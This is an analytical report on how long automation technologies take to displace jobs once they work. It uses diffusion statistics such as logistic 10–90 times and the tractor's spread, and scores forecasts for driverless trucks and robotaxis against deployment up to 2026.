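# How fast automation technologies displace occupations once they work

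## The stages between a working machine and lost jobs, and how long they have taken

Technological displacement is the fall in an occupation's employment caused by a machine or a program, compared with what would have happened without it. In the twentieth century it affected farm hands, telephone operators and the drivers of horse-drawn wagons. The question here is how many years pass between when a machine can do the work and when the jobs disappear. Most people who ask this today have artificial intelligence in mind. Their forecasts range from a few years to several decades, and they disagree partly about what earlier technologies did and how good a guide they are.

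Many American farmers were buying tractors for more than a decade before farm work began to shrink. Ford introduced the Fordson, the first commercially successful tractor, in 1917, and it made up nearly half of American tractor sales in the 1920s (Gross 2016, *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*). Yet Americans worked about as many hours on farms in 1930 as in 1910. Those hours then fell by 76 per cent over the next forty years, according to Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. The tractor was not the only cause of that fall.

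### From invention to displaced workers

Several stages lie between the machine and the lost job, and people who argue about "the lag" often have different ones in mind.

In *Time for a Change*, Grübler (1995) follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in separating invention, the first demonstration that something can be done, from innovation, its first commercial use, and diffusion, the spread that follows. Enrico Fermi's Chicago reactor of 1942 was the invention of nuclear power. The Shippingport plant began generating commercial electricity fifteen years later, and reactors took more than thirty years after that to supply about a fifth of American electricity. The fifteen-year gap between invention and first commercial use is at the short end of the typical range, which Grübler puts at fifteen to forty years for several hundred major innovations of the past two centuries.

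Here, a machine works when it does a stated task for paying customers, in stated conditions, without a person standing by at the machine to take over. A tractor with a driver meets this definition because its task is to pull the implement, which horses used to do. Whether a machine works depends heavily on the conditions. The Fordson could plough, but it sat too low to pass between rows of growing corn without wrecking them. Tractors therefore met the needs of wheat growers in North Dakota, but only some of the needs of corn growers in Iowa until International Harvester began selling a high-clearance model, the Farmall, in 1925.

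First sale is the date on which a customer can first buy the machine or its service. It may come before the machine works in the strict sense, because some makers sell machines that still need someone to supervise them. It may also come well before there is much to buy. Gort notes in *A Model of Diffusion In the Production of an Innovation* that the time between a product's commercial introduction and the entry of competing makers varies greatly.

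Adoption is the share of potential users (firms, farms, vehicles, workers) that use the technology at all. Depth of use is the share of suitable work that adopters use it for. If a farm ploughs with a tractor but does everything else with six horses, it has adopted the tractor, but its depth of use is low.

The next stage is labour saved, which is the hours no longer needed to produce the same output, minus any new work of tending the machine. Labour saved leads to fewer jobs only if output does not grow enough to absorb it and employers cut posts instead of giving people other work. Workers are displaced only if they lose their jobs to the technology. An occupation can also shrink by attrition, through retirements, departures and reduced hiring, and this can go on for decades with hardly any dismissals.

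An adoption lag is meaningful only when both the event that starts it and the level of adoption that ends it are specified. Hours of farm work began to fall in 1930, which was sixty years after the first steam tractors of about 1870, thirteen years after the Fordson and, for a corn grower, five years after the Farmall. The farm workforce took longer to halve. Manuelli and Seshadri put it at 11.67 million full-time equivalents in 1910 and 5.97 million in 1960, forty-three years after the Fordson.

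### The logistic curve and the 10–90 time

Most measurements of diffusion rest on one simple curve. Let *a* be adoption as a fraction of its final level, so that *a* runs from 0 to 1 even if a fifth of firms never adopt. The logistic curve comes from the equation

da/dt = κa(1 − a)

in which κ (kappa) sets the speed. Growth is slow at the start because there are few users, slow at the end because there are few left to join, and fastest in the middle, where it equals κ/4 a year. The result is an S. Dividing both sides by a(1 − a) and integrating gives

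ln[a/(1 − a)] = κ(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half its final level. When *a* is 0.9 the ratio a/(1 − a) is 9, and when *a* is 0.1 it is 1/9. The years between those two points, the 10–90 time, are therefore

(ln 9 − ln 1/9)/κ = ln 81/κ ≈ 4.39/κ

The 10–90 time leaves out the early years of adoption, as an invented example shows. An occupation employs 100,000 people, ten in each of 10,000 firms, and 8,000 of the firms will eventually use a machine. If κ is 0.3 a year, the 10–90 time is just under 15 years. Counting from when 80 firms have the machine, 1 per cent of the final number, it takes eight years to reach 800 firms. Half of the eventual adopters have it after a little over 15 years, and 7,200 firms, or 90 per cent, after nearly 23. The 10–90 time omits the first eight years, when adoption is slow and people argue over whether the machine will ever catch on.

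Job losses also depend on how much of the work adopters give to the machine. Suppose it suits 60 per cent of the occupation's hours and adopters use it for half of that work. Each adopting firm then saves 30 per cent of its labour, and at the 90 per cent mark the occupation needs 21.6 per cent fewer hours for the same output. If demand for that output has meanwhile grown by 1 per cent a year, employment is less than 2 per cent below where it began. Displacement is still 21.6 per cent of the employment there would have been without the machine, because the occupation would have grown by a quarter. Workers can also be dismissed while total employment stays nearly steady. A ten-person firm that installs the machine within a year needs three fewer workers, and ordinary departures might account for only one.

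Quite different causes can produce an S-shaped adoption curve, so the shape does not justify treating κ as a property of the technology and extrapolating it from the first few years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a review by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes "epidemic" models, in which firms learn from earlier users, and "rank" models, in which firms differ in size or skills and so find the machine worth buying at different dates. Manuelli and Seshadri reproduce the tractor's S-curve from rising farm wages and improving tractors alone, with no learning and no obstacles. Had wages risen ten years earlier, the curve would have looked different. Griliches, the economist who made the logistic standard in this field, later remarked that it treats time as essentially exogenous, so adoption rises because the years pass and the equation leaves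 out whatever drives it.

### Measured times within one country

The founding study of how technologies spread, Griliches (1957), *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in American states and crop-reporting districts. It described the differences among them by when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. From those estimates, Manuelli and Seshadri calculate that adoption took 4 to 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. Hybrid corn required no capital investment and raised yields by about 20 per cent, according to the lecture slides *Technology Diffusion* (Stokey, 2018), which helps explain why adoption was so fast. It rose more steeply where farms grew more corn and where the hybrids' advantage was larger. Because hybrid corn didn't take over any worker's task, it is a poor model for machines that do.

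Equipment has generally been slower. Manuelli and Seshadri report that Jovanovic and Lach studied 21 innovations and found an average 10–90 time of 15 years. An earlier version of that work, *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations* (1993), puts the pace at 4.3 per cent of the potential market a year. At a steady 4.3 percentage points a year, going from 10 to 90 per cent would take nearly nineteen years, so the two figures are at least of the same order.

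In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. The time for half of the firms to adopt them ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8, according to Stokey. On a logistic curve, the climb from 1 per cent to half takes ln 99/κ, only slightly longer than the 10–90 time. If Mansfield's first adopters were about one firm in a hundred, his figures are therefore roughly comparable with 10–90 times, and his innovations spread rather quickly by the standards of the other surveys. But he counted firms that had adopted an innovation at all, so a railway would count even if it had only one new locomotive.

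The largest collection is Grübler's, with 265 cases from the United States. The most common range in its histogram is 15 to 30 years, but the mean is 41 years and the standard deviation 42, with a long tail of processes that lasted a century or more. Later authors, including Manuelli and Seshadri, often cite the collection as showing that most technologies take 15 to 30 years, which oversimplifies slightly. A smaller set of 117 cases, which Grübler and colleagues had studied themselves, has a mean of 57.5 years. The larger collection also includes changes that aren't technologies, such as the spread of literacy and the decline of infant mortality, which nobody would expect to happen as fast as the adoption of a machine tool. For a new piece of equipment, 15 to 30 years is probably a reasonable starting estimate, but the margin of error should allow for a much longer process.

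Individual cases give a better feel for the spread.

| Technology | 10–90 time in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, by area | 4–12 | Manuelli and Seshadri, from Griliches's estimates |
| Cars in place of horses on American roads | 12 | Grübler |
| Catalytic converters in American cars | 12 | Grübler |
| Basic oxygen furnaces in steelmaking | over 20 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
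| American canals | 31 | Grübler |
| Steam locomotives | 54 | Manuelli and Seshadri |
| American railway network | 55 | Grübler |
| American surfaced roads | 64 | Grübler |
| Electric arc steel in the United States | nearly 70 | Grübler |

The slow cases are mostly networks that had to be built across a continent, while the fast ones fitted into existing systems, as diesel locomotives did by running on track built for steam. The economist Jeremy Greenwood's work gives 25 years for diesels, but Grübler gives 12 years for diesel and electric locomotives replacing steam. These estimates differ by a factor of two for much the same machines, so any single entry in the table may be off by as much.

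### Arrival in other countries

Those studies follow a technology inside one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) measured how long after its invention a technology arrives in a country. The average was 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. This is closer to the time before a technology starts to spread through an economy, though people sometimes mistakenly quote it as the time the spread takes.

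For most of those countries, no one recorded which firms adopted which technologies. The records hold only totals, such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships or the number of telephones, and Comin and Hobijn infer the date of arrival from the shape of each total over time. Their model treats a technology as a stream of improved versions. Soon after the technology arrives, a country has few versions in use, so each new one adds a lot and use climbs steeply. Later versions add proportionally less, and the climb flattens. In the equation they fit, the logarithm of use depends on national income, a straight-line trend and a term in ln(t − T), where T is the year of arrival. This last term makes the curve bend, and the more sharply it is still bending in a given year, the more recently the technology arrived. How heavily a country uses the technology shifts the whole curve up or down but does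 not affect the estimate of T.

Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, which sets out the method at length, uses merchant shipping as its example. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. From the bend in the tonnage figures, they estimate that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, giving lags of 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. The method is fragile, since nearly a third of the 1,278 pairs of country and technology came out with arrival more than ten years before the invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them. Among the pairs they kept, the draft's mean lag was 47 years and its median was 35, so a few very late arrivals pull the mean up.

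Later studies using the same method give similar results. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and Fink and colleagues give 41 years for 31. These results are not independent confirmation, because the studies also share much of their historical data.

Newer technologies reached countries sooner after their invention. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, an invention made ten years later arrived 4.3 years faster on average, and the pattern was about as strong before 1950 as after. Steamships and railways took roughly a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

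Some of this shortening must come from the data ending in 2003, because recent inventions can enter such a sample only with short lags. A technology invented in 1983 could not show a 45-year lag, and a country that the internet had not yet reached added no long lag to the average. But the cutoff cannot explain all of the shortening, because it does not affect the older technologies. In Fink and colleagues' table, rail freight took 75 years on average to arrive, the telephone 51 and cars 39, and all three had existed for a century or more by 2003.

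The most recent entries in that table need more care. Solar power has a lag of 56 years and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks have a lag of 2, but the difference is partly due to measuring from different stages of development. The solar lag is counted from the first silicon cell, made at Bell Labs in 1954, while the 4G lag is counted from a commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after years of development. The 4G figures also count everyone a network covers, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

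Grübler doubted that technologies were spreading faster. Grübler warned that surveys document more short processes as they get closer to the present, so a rising average speed may be an artefact of the sample. Grübler also allowed that change as a whole could speed up because more technologies were spreading at once, even if no single technology spread faster. This need not contradict Comin and Hobijn, who date the arrival of technologies in new countries, while Grübler timed their spread within the United States. There is fairly good evidence that technologies now cross borders sooner, but much weaker evidence that they then spread faster through a country's firms, which is the stage that matters for jobs.

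### Failures, shallow use and employment

Every study above starts from a technology that spread, so the diffusion times leave out inventions that failed. Grübler observes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of non-starters. He gives the example of the smoke-spark arrester, a device to stop wood-burning locomotives from setting fire to forests and houses. Nineteenth-century inventors took out more than a thousand American patents on it, but none solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam.

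A 10–90 time of 15 years therefore applies only if the technology succeeds, and a forecaster has to estimate the probability of success separately. A machine that already does its task for paying customers is more likely to succeed than a patent, but it can still fail. Makers sold steam tractors for ploughing and threshing for some forty years, yet adoption on American farms stayed at effectively zero until 1910. Gross describes the machines as huge, expensive and liable to explode. The tractor that finally spread was a different and much smaller one.

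Nobody knows the final level of adoption until the curve has flattened, which causes a related difficulty. A machine used by 20 per cent of firms today is a quarter of the way to its final level if that level is 80 per cent, and two-thirds of the way if it is 30 per cent. The sample is also missing fast cases. Grübler thought that a fuller record of short-lived phenomena, such as clothing fashions, would have added many brief cases to the histogram. Selection biases the averages in both directions, and no simple correction removes the bias.

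Shallow use is the more serious problem for studying jobs. Counting adopters gives equal weight to a firm that is trying one machine and a firm that has rebuilt its business around it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that a technology's spread no longer followed a logistic curve once they measured how intensively countries used it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced economies do.

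The tractor had the same weakness at the level of a single farm. Gross distinguishes the number of users from the number of uses, and finds that 96 per cent of the tractors built by the four main American makers between 1917 and 1928 were fixed-tread models that could not cultivate row crops. A corn farmer who bought one still needed horses and a driver for cultivating, yet he counts as an adopter just as a wheat farmer who had sold his horses does. Adoption therefore outpaced labour savings, and counts of firms that "use AI" may overstate labour savings in the same way.

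None of these surveys measures how a machine changed employment in an occupation. Grübler's collection does include shifts between classes of job, such as Americans' move from farming to manufacturing and then to services, which took some two hundred years. But that shift happened across the whole economy, and no single technology drove it. Converting an adoption curve into a number of jobs requires the other quantities in the invented example: depth of use, hours saved, growth in demand and the rate at which people leave the occupation anyway. The surveys contain almost nothing on these except depth of use.

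Gross estimates that if tractors had spread through the corn regions as quickly as they did through the wheat regions, the Midwest would have had about a quarter more of them in 1930, and the yearly saving in labour would have equalled 10.2 per cent of the region's farm employment. Gross calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The figure measures labour saved, and how many farm hands would have lost their jobs depends on what their employers did with the spare hours.

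## What "working" meant in the forecasts for driverless trucks and taxis

Between 2015 and 2020, many companies and analysts put dates on driverless vehicles, so their forecasts can be checked stage by stage. Many expected cars to carry their first passengers without a driver by about 2022, and they were right in one place, the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a paid service there to the general public in October 2020, with nobody at the wheel. The forecasters disagreed far more about how soon driverless cars would take over once they worked, with estimates ranging from a year or so to decades.

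### Four senses of "working"

People who said a driverless vehicle worked, or soon would, could mean any of four things. The least demanding is a supervised demonstration, in which software drives while a person stays ready to take over. In October 2016 a truck from Otto, a company Uber had bought, took a load of beer to Colorado Springs while a professional driver watched from the sleeping berth. Quartz still called it the first driverless delivery in the United States.

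An empty run is a trip with nobody aboard, even if it happens only once, on a closed road, with no customer. Starsky Robotics, a small trucking company, made such a run in February 2018, when its truck drove eight miles on a closed rural road in Florida. *Self-driving trucks in US offer window into where machines may replace humans*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a reporter's ride with the company later that year on Interstate 75, a public road, where an employee still sat behind the wheel.

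In this report so far, "working" has meant that a service regularly carries passengers or freight for money, in stated conditions, with nobody in the vehicle to take over. Waymo began selling rides in Phoenix in December 2018, but at first trained drivers sat in the cars, so its service met this standard only later.

Finally, a service is profitable when it earns more than it costs, at a scale where its owner has reason to keep adding vehicles. Investors can fund a loss-making driverless service for years, but they seem unlikely to fund one that replaces most of a country's drivers. Jeff Mason of the trade publication FreightWaves told The Christian Science Monitor that going from a couple of controlled runs a week to commercial viability was "a huge leap".

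Even a service with nobody in the cab may save little labour. Starsky planned to have drivers in an office steer its trucks by remote control between the highway and the depot. If each truck needed its own remote driver for most of the day, the number of drivers would hardly change.

### The companies' dates

Ford made one of the clearer forecasts in August 2016, when it announced that it intended to have a "high-volume" car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride service in 2021. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reprints the press release, which puts the car at level 4 on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale. A level 4 car needs no human driver, but only within a limited area or set of conditions. Ford was therefore forecasting a large driverless service when it expected to have about 30 test cars by the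 end of 2016.

BMW's target for the same year was much looser. BMW Group (2016) promised to work with the chipmaker Intel and the vision-software firm Mobileye to bring "highly and fully automated driving" into series production by 2021. That phrase covered "eyes off" (level 3), "mind off" (level 4) and "driver off" (level 5), and only level 5 meant having no human driver inside. A car that let its owner read on the motorway would have met part of the target without replacing any taxi drivers.

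The most famous forecast came from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, at an event for investors in April 2019. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* reports his prediction that Tesla's software would have all its features by the end of 2019. By the second quarter of 2020 it would be good enough, in Tesla's view, that nobody in the car would need to pay attention, and by the end of that year regulators in at least some places would agree. Musk also said that "next year for sure" there would be over a million robotaxis on the road. He could name such a large number because customers would supply the cars, so Tesla would not have to build a taxi fleet. Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla’s Costly New Calling* says customers would add their own cars to a shared network, and the cars would drive around with no one inside. Musk was therefore forecasting a driverless service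 and allowing almost no time for it to spread.

Dennin lists Musk's earlier predictions: in 2013, self-driving for 90 per cent of miles within three years; in 2015, full self-driving by June 2018; and in 2017, a car in which the driver could sleep in about two years. In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Tesla was still planning to launch "unsupervised" driving in Austin that June.

John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder and president, forecast in September 2016 that most of the company's rides would be in self-driving cars within five years (Krisher 2016, in *Exec*; CNN, *Lyft's 10-year plan*, 2016). CNN also reports that he expected all Lyft rides to be autonomous within ten. At the time, Lyft was only testing cars in San Francisco and Phoenix. A majority of rides is a measure of how far a technology has spread, and Zimmer's date would have been bold even if the cars had been ready at once.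 If a driverless service had opened that day and immediately taken 1 per cent of Lyft's rides, it would have needed a 10–90 time of under five years to reach half of them by his date along a logistic curve. Hybrid corn spread that fast in some areas, but farmers did not have to buy new equipment to plant it.

Waymo's own forecast was about the size of its fleet. In March 2018 Waymo (2018) said it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACE cars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips a day. That was ambitious, since each car would have had to make about 50 trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that the same deal covered up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, which meant by about 2022. Only Jaguar's version has a checkable date, and because it says "up to", a smaller number of cars could still meet it.

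### The slower forecasts

In late 2016, Quartz reported forecasts of two different events in truck automation. A venture investor predicted that automated commercial trucks would be on the road in "three years, at most." Truckers in discussion groups in Columbus, Ohio, guessed that real job losses were 40 years away or more. Both could have been right, since automated trucks could be on the road decades before they caused real job losses.

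The best sceptical forecasts estimated separately when the vehicle would work and how long it would then take to spread. FreightWaves' *Autonomous vehicle timeline* describes a talk in which Tom Dingus, director of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, based his forecast on automatic emergency braking. Engineers had begun testing it about twenty years earlier, but it reached American cars only in 2013, and one projection had it in half of all cars by 2026. Dingus said that, on the same pattern, half of cars would be substantially automated 13 years after the technology was nearly perfect, and 90 per cent after 27. He also gave the dates 2035 and 2049, which imply that the technology would be nearly perfect in about 2022. Nobody could buy such a car in 2022, so if his intervals are right, both dates are too early.

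Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, used scenarios from Securing America's Future Energy, the advocacy group that commissioned the study. Shared driverless cars first appear in these scenarios around 2020, about when Waymo's did. Trucks reach the turning point towards driving alone on some routes in 2030 or 2031, and towards full autonomy in 2040 or 2045. Groshen and colleagues assumed that trucks able to drive alone only on some routes would eliminate a tenth of the jobs that full autonomy eventually would. They estimated that automation would eliminate 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over thirty years, with few losses before 2030 and a peak of about 100,000 a year in the 2040s. They offered these figures as a gauge of the possible disruption, explicitly not as a definitive forecast.

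Goldman Sachs was also among the slow forecasters, although people often quote its 2017 figure of 25,000 driving jobs lost a month as if the losses were imminent. FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines* quotes a passage in which Goldman Sachs expected losses to peak at that rate "about 25 years from now", or around 2042, because driverless vehicles would replace the existing stock slowly. The figure covered drivers of trucks, buses and taxis. A table in the Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* presents the peak as the rate at which losses would start, under a heading that mentions only trucking.

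The same FreightWaves article reports a forecast of much faster change from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. Its secretary-general thought driverless trucks could be a regular presence on many roads within ten years, or by about 2027. The Forum also said they could eliminate 70 per cent of truck-driving jobs by 2030, though The Christian Science Monitor gives its figure as half. If regular use began only near the end of those ten years, trucking companies would have about three years to replace most of their drivers. Groshen and colleagues allowed ten years or more just for trucks to go from driving alone on some routes to doing so nearly everywhere.

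In *Betting against techno-unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Daniel Lemire bet $100 against another fast forecast. The writer Calum Chace had predicted that official statistics would show fewer than 250,000 tractor-trailer drivers in the United States by 2030, down from about 1.7 million. Lemire pointed out the wide gap between what is technically possible and what organisations manage to deploy. His extreme example of a shrinking occupation was American newspaper journalism, which by his figures fell from half a million jobs in 1990 to 180,000 in 2016, a loss of 64 per cent in 26 years. Chace's forecast required a loss of 85 per cent in 13 years. If there were still 1.7 million drivers at the end of 2026, the number would have to fall by about 38 per cent a year for Chace to win.

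GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that groups representing truck drivers expected automated trucks to have an operator aboard at all times. Most of the stakeholders it consulted thought any effect on the workforce would take time. In 2017, Chris Spear, head of the American Trucking Associations, thought driverless trucks were still decades away.

### How many drivers the forecasts covered

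A forecast of lost jobs can be wrong about how many people hold the job, as well as when they will lose it. In *Truck-Driving Jobs*, Gittleman and Monaco (2020) argue that media accounts of the imminent loss of millions of trucking jobs were overstated, partly because reporters misread the federal classification of occupations and counted too many truck drivers. They also point out that truck drivers do work besides driving, which employers will still need someone to do, and that long-haul trucking, which is much easier to automate than short-haul, accounts for only a minority of the jobs.

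*Beyond the headlines* makes this miscount when it describes 1.7 million Americans as long-haul truckers. Lemire gives the same number for everyone who drives a tractor-trailer, and many of those drivers work locally. Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who spent six months driving a truck for his research, estimated that automation could replace 294,000 long-distance drivers, about 17 per cent of the 1.7 million. The estimate comes from a report, summarised in The Christian Science Monitor, for a labour research centre at Berkeley and a Silicon Valley group. Viscelli also expected automation to create more short-haul jobs eventually, though probably worse-paid ones.

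Groshen and colleagues reached a much higher number, close to a million heavy-truck jobs, because they assumed that trucks would eventually need no driver on nearly all routes. Their number differs from Viscelli's largely because the two assume different operating domains, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which a driverless vehicle is able and allowed to run. Some widely quoted totals have no date. The Center for Global Policy Solutions estimated the jobs at stake "if a rapid transition" happened, which is an estimate of exposure and cannot be right or wrong by any particular year.

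### The scores

The table leaves out undated estimates. Where a forecaster gave only a number of years, the due date is that many years after the forecast.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor: automated commercial trucks on the road | 2019 | First regular driverless freight runs on US highways in 2025 | Readiness, over five years |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 2020 | None in 2020; Tesla's service opened in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car | Readiness, about five years or more |
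| Ford: high-volume level 4 car in ride service | 2021 | Never entered service; Ford shut down Argo AI, which was building the system, in 2022 | Readiness, never met |
| BMW: highly and fully automated driving in series production | 2021 | Level 3 on sale in Germany in 2024; no "driver off" car | Readiness |
| Zimmer: most Lyft rides autonomous | 2021 | People still drive most of them | Both |
| Jaguar and Waymo: up to 20,000 cars | 2022 | Fewer than 1,000 cars in mid-2024 | Mostly deployment |
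| Zimmer: all Lyft rides autonomous | 2026 | As above | Both |
| International Transport Forum: half to 70 per cent of truck-driving jobs gone | 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Chace: fewer than 250,000 tractor-trailer drivers | 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Groshen and colleagues: large losses begin only after this date | 2030 | Not yet due | – |
| Dingus: half of cars substantially automated | 2035 | Not yet due, but the technology was not ready in 2022 | Readiness, so far |
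| Spear: driverless trucks | 2037 or later | First regular driverless freight runs on US highways in 2025 | Readiness, too pessimistic |
| Goldman Sachs: peak of 25,000 driving jobs lost a month | About 2042 | Not yet due | – |
| Ohio truckers: real job losses | 2056 or later | Not yet due | – |

Every company forecast that has come due failed, at least in part. The sceptics' forecasts about jobs look better, mainly because few of them have come due. Spear's forecast was wrong because driverless trucks came sooner than it predicted. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty cab in spring 2025, eight years after Spear spoke. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request, so a stricter definition of "working" could give a later date.

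The last column separates two errors. Let r be the date on which a forecaster expected the vehicle to work and d the date on which he expected it to reach some level of use. Let R and D be the dates on which those things really happened. The total error is then

D − d = (R − r) + [(D − R) − (d − r)]

The first term is the readiness error, or how many years later than predicted the vehicle worked. The term in square brackets is the deployment error, or how many extra years the vehicle took to spread once it worked.

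Zimmer's forecast for 2021 shows how much the split between readiness error and deployment error depends on judgement. The news reports give no date on which he expected the cars to be ready. The most charitable guess is September 2016, when he made the forecast, which leaves five years for deployment. If Waymo's opening in October 2020 counts as readiness, the readiness error is about four years. More than six years have since passed without autonomous cars taking most of Lyft's rides, so the deployment error is already more than one year. If he instead expected the cars to be ready in 2019, the readiness error falls to about one year and the deployment error rises to more than four.

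Whether Ford's forecast was right also depends on whose vehicle counts. Ford's own car never worked, so as a forecast about Ford, it failed completely on readiness. But a taxi driver is affected the same way whichever company's car takes the passenger. As a forecast that the technology would put a level 4 car in commercial ride service by 2021, it came true a few months early, though Ford was wrong to expect high volume.

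The weakest point in this scoring is treating a few suburbs of Phoenix as the place where driverless taxis "worked". Those suburbs are sunny and have wide streets, and Waymo's cars could not yet carry the public without a driver in San Francisco, let alone in a Minnesota winter. One could fairly argue that the technology wasn't ready in most cities for years after 2020, and that much of the apparent deployment error is really readiness error repeated in city after city. Both kinds of error probably contributed to Waymo's shortfall in Jaguars. The company had a working service but expanded it much more slowly than planned, partly because each new city required more work on the driving itself.

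### Whether a late machine also spreads slowly

If driverless cars arrived years later than Musk and the carmakers expected, does that make it likelier that drivers will lose their jobs slowly?

Some of the problems that delay a first driverless service also delay its spread. Groshen and colleagues list several that recur in each new place: extreme weather, customers' trust, the safety standard that regulators demand, and whether a suburb or rural area has enough demand to keep a fleet busy. Dingus thought the public would hold driverless cars to a far higher standard than human drivers. He said Americans put up with about 37,000 road deaths a year but would not get into a robotic taxi if robotic taxis killed 15,000. A standard that strict delays the first service and then every extension of it. Forecasters who overlooked the obstacles to building the car have probably also overlooked obstacles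 to deploying it widely, so their deployment dates should be discounted even more heavily.

However, the date on which a machine first works depends on how hard it is to invent, while its spread depends more on costs, wages and what else its buyers need. Steam tractors failed to catch on for some forty years, but the smaller petrol tractor then spread across the wheat country within a couple of decades. A delay can even speed up adoption, because by the time the machine works, its makers may have raised the capital, regulators may have written the rules, and customers may have grown used to the idea. Software makes a fast spread after a long delay more plausible. Musk's million robotaxis were mostly to be cars that customers already owned, so if a software update ever made millions of existing cars safe to run empty, deployment could still be very fast despite Tesla's missed dates.

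On balance, missed readiness dates are weak evidence about the pace of displacement, though they are a good reason to distrust the next readiness date from the same people. They are also some evidence about pace where the cause of the delay, such as bad weather, has to be overcome again in each new place. But a forecaster who stretches the deployment period in proportion to the delay is counting one error twice. Deployment since a driverless service opened is much better evidence. For taxis, it supports the slower forecasts so far, since people still drive most American ride-hailing trips more than six years after Waymo's opening. For trucks, there is hardly any such evidence yet, because the first regular driverless runs on public highways began only in 2025.

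## Driverless fleets in service and the drivers they compete with

Robotaxis now account for about 15 per cent of ride-hailing spending in three American metropolitan areas. Driverless trucking has barely started. Human drivers' trips and pay have changed in cities with robotaxis, but the evidence that robotaxis caused those changes is weak, and some of it suggests otherwise.

### When the two clocks started

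For taxis, the starting date is 8 October 2020, when Waymo began full commercial service in Phoenix, according to *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* by Gridwise, a company that tracks ride-hail drivers' earnings. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* calls the service Waymo launched in San Francisco in August 2023 the first full-time commercial one in the United States, although the Phoenix service began nearly three years earlier. Those who consider the Phoenix suburbs too easy a test could reasonably use the San Francisco launch as the starting date, which would leave three years of deployment to judge.

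This report dates driverless trucking on highways from spring 2025, when Aurora began runs between Dallas and Houston. A few months earlier, around the turn of the year, its rival Kodiak had begun hauling sand on private roads to oil wells in West Texas for Atlas Energy Solutions, with nobody aboard the trucks. Aurora later put an observer back in the driver's seat but maintained that the observer did not operate the truck. If a truck with an observer does not count as driverless, Aurora's driverless highway service lasted less than a month.

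### Taxis

Waymo does not publish exact fleet figures, so its growth has to be estimated from press reports. It had fewer than 1,000 cars in mid-2024. *The robots arrive, and human drivers take a 6.9% pay cut* (Ghauri, 2025) puts the number at 2,000 in September 2025. City-by-city figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) show at least 3,800 a year later, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), Waymo had 4,000 cars by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed.

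Waymo's fleet took about thirteen months to double. To meet the plan's target of 20,000 cars, it would have to double every six months, and Waymo would have to add more than 1,100 cars a month, compared with about 150 recently. Waymo once expected to reach the same number with Jaguars by about 2022. The current plan is more credible because Waymo now has a working service in over a dozen cities and money set aside for cars, but it requires much faster expansion than the company has ever managed.

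California is the best place to count rides because the state's Public Utilities Commission requires operators to report them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, its busiest month so far. That is about 51,000 a day, and 50 per cent more than in September 2025. However, third-quarter rides fell 3 per cent from the second quarter, to 4.08 million. Waymo had kept its cars off the freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. It had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each made at most about 24 trips a day on average in September.

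In the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Hubbard offers three possible reasons: the fleet may have outgrown demand, cars may have been preparing for new territory, or Waymo may have spread them inefficiently while the freeways reopened. Abdelhalim found that 46 per cent of miles were empty over the 13.8 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025, and cites a similar estimate, over 40 per cent, for conventional ride-hailing. Rides are a better measure of displacement than miles, because an empty car takes no fare from a human driver. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's miles rose by 18 per cent while its rides fell.

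Tesla's service has far fewer cars than the million Musk predicted. Citing Tesla's earnings report, Mitchell (2026) reports in *Tesla's Robotaxi Numbers Are Heading the Wrong Way* that paid robotaxi miles fell by 36 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, even as the service added cities. Mitchell describes the cars as having no safety driver, but the service began with an employee in each car, and it is unclear how many of those paid miles Tesla drove without one.

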